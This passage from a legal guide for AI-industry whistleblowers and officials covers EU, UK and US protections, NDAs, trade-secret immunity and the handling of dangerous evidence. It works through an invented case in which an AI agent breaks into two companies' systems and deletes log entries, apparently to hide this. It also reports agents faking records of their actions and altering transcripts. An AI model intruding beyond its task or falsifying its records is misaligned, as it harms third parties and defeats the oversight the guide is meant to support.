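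These deadlines help to determine when she can go public. She keeps her protection if she goes public after reporting to the authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. An internal report alone isn't enough. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence. SB 53 doesn't protect going public, even if the Attorney General never acts on a report.

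In the EU, an employee who is demoted after reporting a breach has to show only that she made the report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the demotion was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had duly justified grounds. If the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had worked in the EU, and her objections had counted as a report of a breach, OpenAI would have had to prove that its stated reason justified the dismissal.

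### Article 87 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, was not on the Directive's original list. Article 87 of the Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This protection began on 2 August 2026. On the same day, national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, began enforcing the Act.

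Before that date, an insider had protection only if the reported conduct also breached a law already on the list. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) names product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security as areas where this could happen. An employee who reported in July 2026 that a model was leaking users' personal data was therefore more likely to be protected than one who reported that the developer had skipped a risk evaluation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission warned insiders at the time that they had no legal protection if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act. Someone who reported before August could file again so that at least one report clearly falls under the Directive.

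### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online tool for insiders on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). An insider can file a report in any official EU language and attach documents. She then receives a secure inbox, where AI Office staff can post questions and she can answer without giving her name. She doesn't need a lawyer to report anonymously, as she would at the SEC. If the company identifies her anyway, the Directive protects her.

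Pingen reports that the office commits to confirming receipt within seven working days and to saying within fourteen whether it has the power to handle the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The office also has two complaints channels, which an insider could easily mistake for the whistleblower tool. The table is based on Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) and a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*.

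| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models; breaches involving AI systems that the office supervises | Yes |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches involving those AI systems, but not the duties of general-purpose model providers | No |
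| Downstream complaints | Companies that build on another company's model | Breaches of the model provider's duties | No |

An insider at a frontier developer who used the general complaints form would give up her anonymity, and the office might then tell her to take a complaint about the model itself elsewhere.

The European Commission's official page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives no figures on the tool's use. Each year, member states must send the Commission any statistics they have on reports to their own authorities, but this duty doesn't extend to the AI Office. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports the tool has received or whether any led to an investigation.

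The office can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, some about model security and outside evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that developers of some of the most advanced models received them, and that misleading answers can lead to fines. An insider's report is especially useful to officials at this stage, because they can compare it with what the company has told them. They may be slow to do so, since the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

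### Where EU protection stops

**A danger that breaches no EU rule** falls outside the Directive, which mentions imminent or manifest danger only to determine when someone may go public about a breach. But many dangers do involve a breach, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. For example, an employee may be able to prove that nobody tested whether a model could manipulate people, even without proof that it does.

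Unreleased models are a harder case. It is unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, according to a guide for insiders by Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer could claim this exemption for an experimental model, but the claim would be weak if the company meant to sell the model.

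**National laws differ.** Koivula and Koch report that every member state had passed an implementing law by July 2025. They also report that a 2024 Commission review found faults in several of these laws, including in which breaches they covered and how they protected people from retaliation. Some authorities don't accept anonymous reports. When the guide was written, before August 2026, Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not designated a regulator to receive reports about AI.

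France's whistleblower law, amended in 2022, goes further than the Directive requires. It also protects people who report a threat or harm to the public interest, even if no rule has been broken. For a safety researcher who wants to report a legal danger, this protection may matter more than anything in the Directive.

An employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool to report on a model sold in Europe because she is professionally connected to the model's provider, and the office can act on her report. But the Directive protects her only if EU law governs her working relationship. According to Koivula and Koch, that condition covers people who work in the EU on a foreign contract and people who work abroad on an EU contract, whatever their citizenship. An ordinary Californian employee is not protected because she works outside the EU and her contract is not an EU one.

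California law wouldn't protect her either. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient of protected reports, and section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal, state and local rules, so a breach of the AI Act alone wouldn't count. Her main safeguard would be the tool's anonymity, and if that failed, the AI Office could do little to save her job. If the same facts also suggest a breach of SB 53, reporting to the Attorney General first would be much safer.

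### The Public Interest Disclosure Act

In Great Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects whistleblowers through rules it added to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Northern Ireland has separate legislation.

A worker's disclosure is a "qualifying disclosure" if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The danger doesn't have to break a law or threaten a minimum number of people. A breach of foreign law also counts, so an engineer in London can report a violation of SB 53 or the AI Act.

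An AI insider should rarely have difficulty meeting the public interest test. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), employment tribunals look at how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is, what interests are at stake and who is responsible. A disclosure about a dangerous model from a large company would be strong on all four factors. The Act protects employees, agency workers and trainees, but not non-executive directors, volunteers or most self-employed people. A freelance model tester therefore has better protection in France than in the United Kingdom.

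A disclosure that qualifies must also go to the right person. The employer is the easiest choice, because the worker needs only the reasonable beliefs already described. To report to a regulator, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. The regulator must be a "prescribed person", meaning one listed in the UK government's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014), and the report must concern a subject for which it is listed. An amending order (UK government, 2023) added services covered by the Online Safety Act to the subjects listed for Ofcom, the communications regulator. This change helps workers reporting on a social media company, but it may not cover reports about a model still in testing.

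There are more than 90 prescribed persons, and none is known to cover frontier AI specifically. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* explains that the previous government chose not to create a single AI regulator and left existing regulators to apply general principles. An insider has to frame her concern as one that an existing regulator covers. She can go to the Information Commissioner if a model has exposed personal data. The Health and Safety Executive can hear about dangers to the public from work activities, but for an office the responsible body may be the local council, which is unlikely to employ anyone who can interpret an AI agent's logs. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but only for subjects that other prescribed persons already cover.

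The AI Security Institute, the government's team for testing advanced models, would understand such a report best. But it is a research organisation, not a regulator, and an insider should check whether the current list names it before assuming that a report to it has the same protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, has criticised this arrangement. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it found that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no link to regulatory action. The AI Security Institute therefore couldn't compel a developer to hand over its logs.

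The law can also protect reports to people who are not on the list. The worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. She must meet one of several further conditions, such as having already told her employer substantially the same thing, and a tribunal must find the disclosure reasonable in all the circumstances, including who received it. A confidential report to the AI Security Institute should pass that last test more easily than a post on social media, but she won't know whether she is protected until a tribunal has decided.

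### The reform proposals

On 12 October 2026 the UK government opened a consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). It asks whether the listed kinds of wrongdoing cover AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). A wider list would help an engineer who knows that a model's weights are badly protected but can't say whose safety that endangers, though the lack of a regulator is a bigger problem for most AI insiders.

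The government is also considering whether to drop the "substantially true" requirement for reports to regulators. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026), the government may also help people find the right prescribed person, either through an AI-assisted tool, its preferred option, or through a body that forwards reports. Neither option would help much with a concern that no regulator covers.

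Whistleblowing reforms under consultation in the UK might require employers with 50 or more staff to set up whistleblowing procedures and follow up reports. Employers currently have no general duty to investigate a disclosure or tell the whistleblower what happened, according to Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). The consultation also covers rewards for reporting economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office, but these would rarely apply to a safety concern.

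Campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower that could direct investigations and order compensation. Devonshires' *A Wind Of Change Is Blowing* (2025) describes a series of bills since 2020, the earlier of which fell before a second reading. The government has said it doesn't think a new body is necessary, but it is asking for views in a consultation that closes on 8 January 2027. An insider deciding now has to rely on the existing law, since the government is expected to respond later that year, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

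### The tester in Paris and in London

Suppose the tester in the invented case works in her company's Paris office on a French contract, and the company sells the same model in Europe. The false sentence in the transparency report would help her less there than in California, because the AI Act has no general ban on false public statements about risk.

Her better argument in Paris is that the company never properly assessed or reduced the risk of an agent breaking into other companies' systems. She could add that it failed to report a serious incident. But the Act ties serious incidents to harms such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property, and none seems to have occurred. She doesn't have to meet SB 53's thresholds for deaths or damage. If a court decided that no EU rule covered the episode, she could still argue that she had reported a threat to the public interest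 under French law.

The false sentence is still evidence that the company tried to conceal a breach. The company could also face a fine for misleading the AI Office if it repeated the sentence in reply to a request from the office.

An employee can now use the EU AI Office's reporting tool without going through her company's legal department. Her manager could probably identify her even if she reported anonymously, but if he demoted her, the company would have to justify the demotion in court. If the office took no appropriate action within the deadline, she could give a newspaper the information necessary to reveal the breach.

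In London, her memo may already be a protected disclosure if she had reason to think it showed that the agent had endangered someone or that the company was breaking a legal obligation. A second memo, about the false sentence, would be safer because it would report a breach of SB 53. The law protects her when she writes to her managers, but they have already told her to drop the matter.

She has no equivalent of the AI Office to report to outside the company. The Information Commissioner could take the case if the two outside companies' systems held personal data. Otherwise, she would have to use the fallback route to reach the AI Security Institute or the AI Office in Brussels, whose tool is also open to her. She has already told her employer about the intrusion in her memo, which meets one of the conditions for that route. A tribunal would still have to agree that her choice of recipient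 was reasonable. If the company dismissed her, she would win only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal.

If a colleague in the Paris office has seen the same logs through work, that colleague can report them with much less risk.

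## What may be handed over: confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and dangerous information

The tester in the invented case must decide what to give the official she chooses. Her contract forbids her to disclose test results, and the logs may contain trade secrets and the password that the agent used to enter other companies' systems. A law that lets her break the contract doesn't necessarily protect her from a trade-secret lawsuit. Even with both legal protections, emailing a working password would be unsafe.

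### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The news site Vox revealed the terms that month. According to its article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging that the nondisclosure agreement existed would have violated it. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In two cases Vox examined, the offer expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer.

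Staff who kept their equity also couldn't be sure of being able to sell it. OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff mostly depended on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy units from staff. Vox reported that OpenAI had warned people who didn't sign that it might exclude them from these sales. Sayidali and colleagues argue that tender offers give AI companies in general great leverage over their staff.

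Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have taken away his right to criticise the company. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he has estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He still wasn't free to publish internal documents, because he remained bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined.

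OpenAI backed down within about a week of Vox's first article. In a memo to former employees on 23 May, which CNBC saw, the company said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not people had signed. It promised to remove the non-disparagement term from its standard paperwork and to release former staff from it, unless the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees. The exception probably applies to senior people who had negotiated a promise that OpenAI wouldn't criticise them either.

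OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he had not known about the equity threat. Business Insider reports that Vox then published documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave the company sweeping powers. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the passages granting those powers. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity. If so, the threat may have kept people quiet for years without being carried out.

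The May memo dealt with criticism and left confidentiality duties in place. When insiders complained to the SEC that July, they objected to four terms, according to The Daily Upside:

- a ban on disparagement with no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a duty to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- a duty to keep the agreements themselves confidential
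- a waiver of the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The consent requirement may be the most damaging of these, because an employee who asks for consent tells the company that she is about to report it.

### When a court will not enforce an NDA

American courts usually enforce contracts that adults sign voluntarily, but not promises that would harm an important public policy. In *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the Supreme Court weighed the interest in enforcing a promise against the harm to the public. Under that test, a court should readily refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against an employee who reports a crime to a prosecutor in confidence. But it might enforce the agreement if she tells a city councillor about a danger that breaks no law, and she may find out only after the company has sued her.

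Some statutes are more definite. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to block covered employees' protected reports. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars exit agreements that would stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). The Act would do little for someone whose former employer is building something dangerous but legal.

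Federal labour law also limits these agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a Michigan hospital had broken the law by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, because those terms restricted employees' right to discuss working conditions. Encode warns that such rulings don't give employees general permission to ignore an NDA. The law also excludes supervisors, and an employer would argue that a dangerous model is not a working condition.

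### SEC Rule 21F-17

Most of these laws help an employee only after she has spoken or the company has tried to silence her. SEC Rule 21F-17 applies earlier. It forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC also treats agreement wording that would impede such communication as a violation in itself, so it can act before any employee has tried to report.

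GAO found that the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reporting by November 2024. It brought 11 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, more than in any year before. The largest penalty was $400,000 until September 2023, when the investment firm D.E. Shaw paid $10 million, according to National Law Review's *SEC's Record Sanction Against JP Morgan for Impeding Whistleblowing*. J.P. Morgan then paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative.

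The SEC may object to an agreement even if it includes a sentence preserving the right to report. Two Sigma, another investment firm, included one but also required departing staff to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. National Law Review reports that the SEC objected because an honest whistleblower would have had to identify herself or give up her exit payments.

Under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC has brought fewer of these cases. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) identifies the May 2026 case against Foot Locker, a sportswear chain, as the first under him. About 148 departing employees had signed agreements that let them report to the SEC but made them waive any whistleblower award. The SEC wrote in its order, *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), that it knew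 of no one whom the waiver had deterred and of no attempt to enforce it. It still found a violation and imposed a penalty of $148,000, about $1,000 per employee.

On that reasoning, the award waiver in OpenAI's agreements would have broken the rule even if OpenAI had never mentioned it again. But a penalty of $1,000 per employee would be a small expense for a frontier developer. The SEC's reading of its rule is also less secure than the number of cases suggests. Regulatory Oversight points out that all the companies settled and no court has decided whether such wording impedes anyone.

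The rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities law. An NDA that stopped the tester from calling the California Attorney General about a safety incident would not violate the rule, so her protection would have to come from SB 53.

### Why unenforceable agreements still deter people

GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations with experience of disclosures. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive non-disclosure agreements discourage people from reporting. Courts probably wouldn't enforce broadly worded agreements, but employees may not know that. Some also fear the cost of a legal fight, even one they would probably win.

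Sayidali and colleagues cite this as a finding that broad NDAs deter reporting, but the evidence is weaker than that, because GAO chose its interviewees by judgement and did not measure how many people had kept silent. More concretely, Federal Trade Commission officials told GAO that some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate, or had limited their cooperation, because of an NDA. Some agreements required people to tell their employer about any contact with law enforcement. Witnesses sometimes did so before answering the agency's questions, which gave the company under investigation time to prepare its own answers.

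An insider should look for a notification clause before replying to any official. If she finds one, it may not bind her, and her lawyer can often tell her within an hour whether it does.

### The trade-secret immunity

A company can bring separate claims for breach of an NDA and for misuse of trade secrets over one disclosure. The main defence to the trade-secret claim is 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which Congress added in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives immunity from civil and criminal liability under every federal and state trade-secret law, but only if the disclosure meets several conditions.

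The disclosure must be made in confidence, so a letter to the Attorney General's office can qualify, but a press interview or testimony at an open hearing can't. The section separately protects the disclosure of trade secrets in court documents filed under seal.

The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. The insider may reach the official indirectly, for instance through her lawyer. METR does not qualify because it is a private organisation. The EU's AI Office does not qualify either, because it is not part of any American government. An engineer in San Francisco who sends the Office a trade secret therefore has no immunity under this section.

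Her sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, though she doesn't have to prove the violation. If she sends the same file to the Attorney General and to a company that is considering hiring her, her disclosure to the Attorney General may still qualify, but her employer can argue that reporting a violation wasn't her only purpose.

The immunity protects any individual, including the contractors, product engineers and former employees whom SB 53 leaves out. Employers must mention it in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information. An employer that doesn't mention it can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case.

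The section does not excuse breaches of other laws, and it expressly does not authorise unlawful access to material. Relying on it may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee after its cameras filmed him carrying documents out of the building. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. The federal judge refused to dismiss the case because there was no evidence yet of what the documents contained or whether he had used them only for that purpose. The judge also ordered him to give them up in the meantime.

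### The gap for lawful dangers

Suppose a risk analyst finds that a model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Her company describes the result accurately, follows its published safety framework and releases the model anyway. She may not be able to name any law the company has broken.

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to the Attorney General, even if she signed an NDA. But if her evidence reveals how the company trains its safety filters, she has also disclosed a trade secret, and section 1833(b) gives her immunity for that only if she was reporting a suspected violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI also reads the immunity as limited to confidential disclosures about lawbreaking.

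She would have good arguments against a lawsuit. A suit over a protected report looks like retaliation, and SB 53 plainly anticipates trade secrets in such reports, since it directs the Attorney General to consider them before passing a report on. The company would also struggle to show that a confidential letter to a public official had caused it any loss. Criminal charges are unlikely, because federal trade-secret theft requires intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit. No court is known to have ruled on the point, though, and an employee with financial obligations may not want to be the test case.

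She can avoid much of the risk by describing the danger in general terms and giving technical details only when she alleges lawbreaking. The tester is better placed, because she suspects that the false sentence in the transparency report violates SB 53. She can rely on the federal immunity when she gives the Attorney General the details that show the sentence is false. She should leave out details about how the agent was trained, which would add little to that allegation.

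Showing the material to a lawyer first is usually safe. An employee who asks a lawyer whether her company has broken the law is investigating a suspected violation, even if the answer is no. But if the lawyer says no, she would have trouble claiming the immunity for anything she later sent to an official.

### How courts treat copied documents

SB 53 protects "disclosing information" but does not mention taking documents. Three decisions from other fields show what courts consider when deciding how much an employee may copy.

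In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a scientist copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files after learning that her job was ending. She later accused the company of cheating the government out of rights to inventions. The files included other firms' secrets, privileged legal messages and a patent application under a government secrecy order. She argued that public policy should excuse her breach of her confidentiality agreement. The federal appeals court that covers California saw some merit in such an exception, but said an employee would have to show why taking the documents was "reasonably necessary" to her claim. She had taken far too many files to show this, and she had to pay $300,000 towards the company's legal fees.

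Even a small disclosure can go unprotected if the documents are irrelevant to the complaint. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), an insurance adjuster who had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay gave her own lawyers confidential claim files. She had handled the files at work and showed them to nobody else. The company dismissed her, and another federal appeals court sided with the company because the files had nothing to do with unequal pay. The judges considered how she had obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained, why she had handed them over, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking the employer's privacy policy.

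*Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017) involved an internal auditor at an online bank in San Diego who had copied documents, given some to federal regulators and emailed at least one to his mother for safekeeping. The bank sued him. A federal judge refused to throw out his public-policy defences, partly because regulators need documents to investigate a bank, but left for trial the question of whether he had taken more than was reasonable. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own case against the bank.

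Courts are much less forgiving when an employee gives information to a newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for giving information to a Seattle reporter.

How an employee gets access to information also matters. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not break the main federal computer crime law by misusing information they are entitled to access. The tester's access to the logs is part of her job, so opening them again should not violate that law, but using a colleague's password to reach them could. California's computer crime law is broader and can apply to someone who takes data without permission, even if she is allowed to look at it.

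If the tester copied only the few log entries that show the intrusion and gave them only to her lawyer, she would resemble the auditor more than the scientist. She would still be taking a risk that she could avoid if the company were subpoenaed for the entries instead.

### Information that is dangerous in itself

Most secrets harm only their owner when they leak, but some of the information frontier developers hold could harm other people. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a law protecting public disclosure of dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign governments to reproduce them. That risk remains even when the insider means well, and giving the information to a government office doesn't reduce it if the office has poor computer security.

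The case against taking material is clearest for **model weights**. Anyone who has them can run the model outside the company's control and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can reliably recall copies once they spread. An official who wants to check a claim about a model can ask the company for access, and the EU's AI Office can require access to evaluate a model, so an insider never needs to supply the weights.

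**Working exploits** are programs or instructions that break into a system through a flaw. An official needs to know which product has the flaw, how serious it is and whether the company has told the product's maker. The exploit code adds almost nothing to that, and anyone who intercepts it could use it. The usual practice is to tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can coordinate this. Passwords need the same care, because anyone who reads one can use it.

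It can be hard for an insider to judge how dangerous a biological detail is. A software engineer may think a protocol looks like a textbook, while a virologist sees that one line solves the problem that had stopped earlier attempts. An employee can report that a model passed a particular test, what score the company had set as its limit, how outside experts rated the result and what managers decided. She should leave out the model's answers, which a lawyer at the Attorney General's office couldn't evaluate anyway.

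**Export-controlled information** can create liability even if nobody misuses it. The Commerce Department restricts sending some technical knowledge abroad, including how to produce certain pathogens and develop some hacking tools. In January 2025 it also issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Emailing controlled information to Brussels can count as an export, and so can discussing it in California with a foreign citizen who isn't a permanent resident. An insider who wants to use the AI Office's tool should have a lawyer check any technical attachment.

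**Classified information** leaves the least room for judgement. Only someone with the right clearance and a need to know may receive it, which usually rules out a state attorney general's staff and may rule out the insider's own lawyer. She can't solve this by redacting the document, because a programme's existence may itself be classified. Someone who learned of a danger through government work should tell the agency's inspector general that she has a classified concern, without describing it, and ask how to deliver it.

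Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons at a private company may raise the same difficulty. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has marked it secret. A model's answers might therefore be secret even if no government employee has seen them. The government's power to apply this rule to ideas that private people work out themselves has been disputed since 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb and then dropped the case.

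Federal law requires government NDAs to state that they don't override whistleblower rights, but agencies don't always manage this well. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found that the National Security Agency had no overarching policy on these agreements, although several of its offices handled them. If an NDA lacks this statement, that doesn't by itself mean an engineer on an intelligence contract has no right to report.

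### Proving a point without handing over the material

An official can often start with a description. The tester could say that an agent entered two named companies' systems on a certain date, that someone can confirm this from a backup, and that the transparency report contradicts it. She can also name the server, the file and the team that maintains it. A subpoena for one named file is harder for a company to resist or misunderstand than a request for everything about AI safety.

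With this approach, the company might alter or delete the file before producing it. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, reduces this danger because almost any change to the file produces a different string. If the tester recorded the hash and gave it to her lawyer, the Attorney General could later check whether the company had produced the same file she saw. The hash reveals essentially nothing about the file's contents. It can't restore a deleted file, so her lawyer might also ask the Attorney General to promptly demand that the company preserve the logs.

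Redaction is suitable when the evidence is in a few lines of a document and the secrets are elsewhere in it. It often fails because a black box drawn over text in an electronic file may not remove the text underneath. Retyping the relevant lines, or printing and scanning the redacted page, avoids that problem. The insider should say what kind of material she has removed, so that nobody can accuse her of hiding something that helps the company.

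Officials or outside experts can inspect evidence on site if it shouldn't leave the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Inspection keeps copies from spreading, but it requires the company's cooperation or a legal order. It also gives the company notice, so it is a poor choice if managers might tamper with the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

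### Sorting the tester's evidence

The tester's lawyer has contacted the Attorney General's office, which has asked what the tester can provide. The table applies if she is a covered employee and her lawyer passes everything to a named official.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The published transparency report, with the false sentence marked | Give | It is public and contains the statement that she says is untrue |
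| Her memo to her manager and the head of safety | Give, after removing any password or technical detail | It is short, she wrote it, and it shows that managers knew of the intrusion before the company published the report |
| Her NDA and the policy that sends all safety concerns to the legal department | Give | The Attorney General can check from the wording whether they unlawfully restrict reports |
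| The names of the two outside companies and the dates of the intrusions | Give | The companies can't protect themselves until someone warns them |
| The backup logs | Describe only | They may contain secrets and other companies' data; the office can demand them by file name and check the hash |
| The code and instructions for the coding exercise | Describe only | They may be trade secrets, and the false sentence can be disproved without them |
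| The password that the agent used | Do not remove | It may still open the two companies' systems |
| The model's weights | Do not remove | They prove nothing about the sentence, and a leak could not be undone |

A colleague in product who had seen the same records should hand over less, because she would probably have to rely on section 1102.5, which has an exception for trade secrets. She could still give the office the public report, describe the memo, and leave the office to obtain the rest.

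The answer about the logs could change if the tester learned that her manager had ordered the backup to be wiped that night. Her lawyer could ask the Attorney General for an urgent preservation demand, but the demand might arrive too late. She would then have a strong argument that copying was reasonably necessary, provided she took only the entries showing the intrusion, left out the password and gave the copy straight to her lawyer.

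## How officials receive, test and act on a disclosure

The tester's lawyer has described her case to the California Attorney General's office. Suppose the deputy attorney general who must decide what to do about it knows consumer law well but has never read an AI agent's logs. He could fail her by shelving the report or by sending the company a question that only she could have prompted.

### The first conversation

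The deputy should first find out whether anyone is in danger today. He then needs to know how the tester learned of the intrusion, who else knows, whether she can still see the logs, and what her job is, because SB 53 protects only some employees. Before she sends anything, he should ask whether it includes classified information, passwords or legal advice to the company.

The official should be careful about promising confidentiality. California law keeps a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority. The institute also finds no confidentiality requirement for reports to state officials, which overlooks the rule on initial reviews but is a fair warning about what happens after them. If the case goes to court, the company may demand to know where the evidence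 came from. The tester should hear this before she decides how much to say.

An official should also avoid sending an insider to collect evidence. If he tells her which files to copy, a court may treat her as the government's agent, and in a criminal case the company could argue that the search required a warrant. He can instead ask her what records exist and where they are kept, and then demand them from the company.

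The office should keep her name in a separate file that only two or three people can open. A technical detail that only four employees knew could identify her just as well. The deputy should ask her lawyer which details carry that risk and keep them out of emails to other agencies.

### Keeping the material safe

When documents arrive, the deputy should record who sent them and when, store an untouched copy, and work from a duplicate on a computer with no internet connection. If he calculates each file's hash that day, he can later show that nobody in his office altered it. If a page contains a company lawyer's advice, he should stop reading and give it to a colleague outside the case, because a judge might otherwise remove his whole team. If he finds a working password, he should tell the system's owner at once.

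SB 53's exemption from public records law applies only to reports from covered employees. If a product engineer sent the same material, the deputy would have to rely on California's general exemption for investigation files.

### Separating what she saw from what she concluded

An insider's account usually mixes observation, inference and prediction, and an official has to check each differently. A claim is an observation if a second person with the same access would see the same thing. If it is an inference, the official should ask what else could explain the facts and which record would settle it. For a prediction, the official should ask what would have to happen first, by when, and what result would change the insider's mind. The official should also mark anything the insider heard from a colleague and try to speak to that colleague.

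| The tester's claim | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup logs record an agent entering two companies' systems | Observation of the logs | Compare them with the two companies' own access records |
| The agent deleted the entries from the main log | Inference, probably strong | Find the delete command; rule out a routine clean-up program |
| It deleted them to hide what it had done | Inference | Read any reasoning the agent wrote down; have experts repeat the test |
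| The transparency report is false | Inference from two documents | Confirm that both cover the same model and dates, and what the company means by "test environment" |
| The company knew it was false | Observation that two managers answered her memo; inference about whoever wrote the report | Obtain the report's drafts and approval emails |
| It could happen again and do far more harm | Prediction | Ask what the company has changed since |

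Even in the first row, she observed a log and not the intrusion itself. Casar (2026) pointed out in a 2 September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that investigators of the Hugging Face attack had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter transcripts. The two companies' own records are therefore more useful as evidence than a second copy of the developer's.

An official would do better to start with the transparency report, which is much easier to check than the last row, even though the last row is the most frightening.

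### Checking the technical claims

The company will probably deny part of the story, but a denial shouldn't end the inquiry. In a 2024 letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan returned to the complaint about Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing, writing that Microsoft had tested the model in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

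The Institute for Law & AI says that both the Attorney General and California's Office of Emergency Services need access to specialised expertise. They could hire an outside expert, but many of the people best able to read these logs work for a frontier developer or hope to keep one as a client. The field is also small enough that the expert may know the tester. The deputy can reduce that risk by sending the expert a short extract with names removed and asking a narrow question, such as whether a command came from the agent or from a scheduled program.

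An official shouldn't treat a published outside assessment as a substitute for his own interviews. Apollo Research is one of the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. According to its description of the terms, quoted by thezvi, it can't publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. An employee could therefore tell Apollo something important that its report leaves out.

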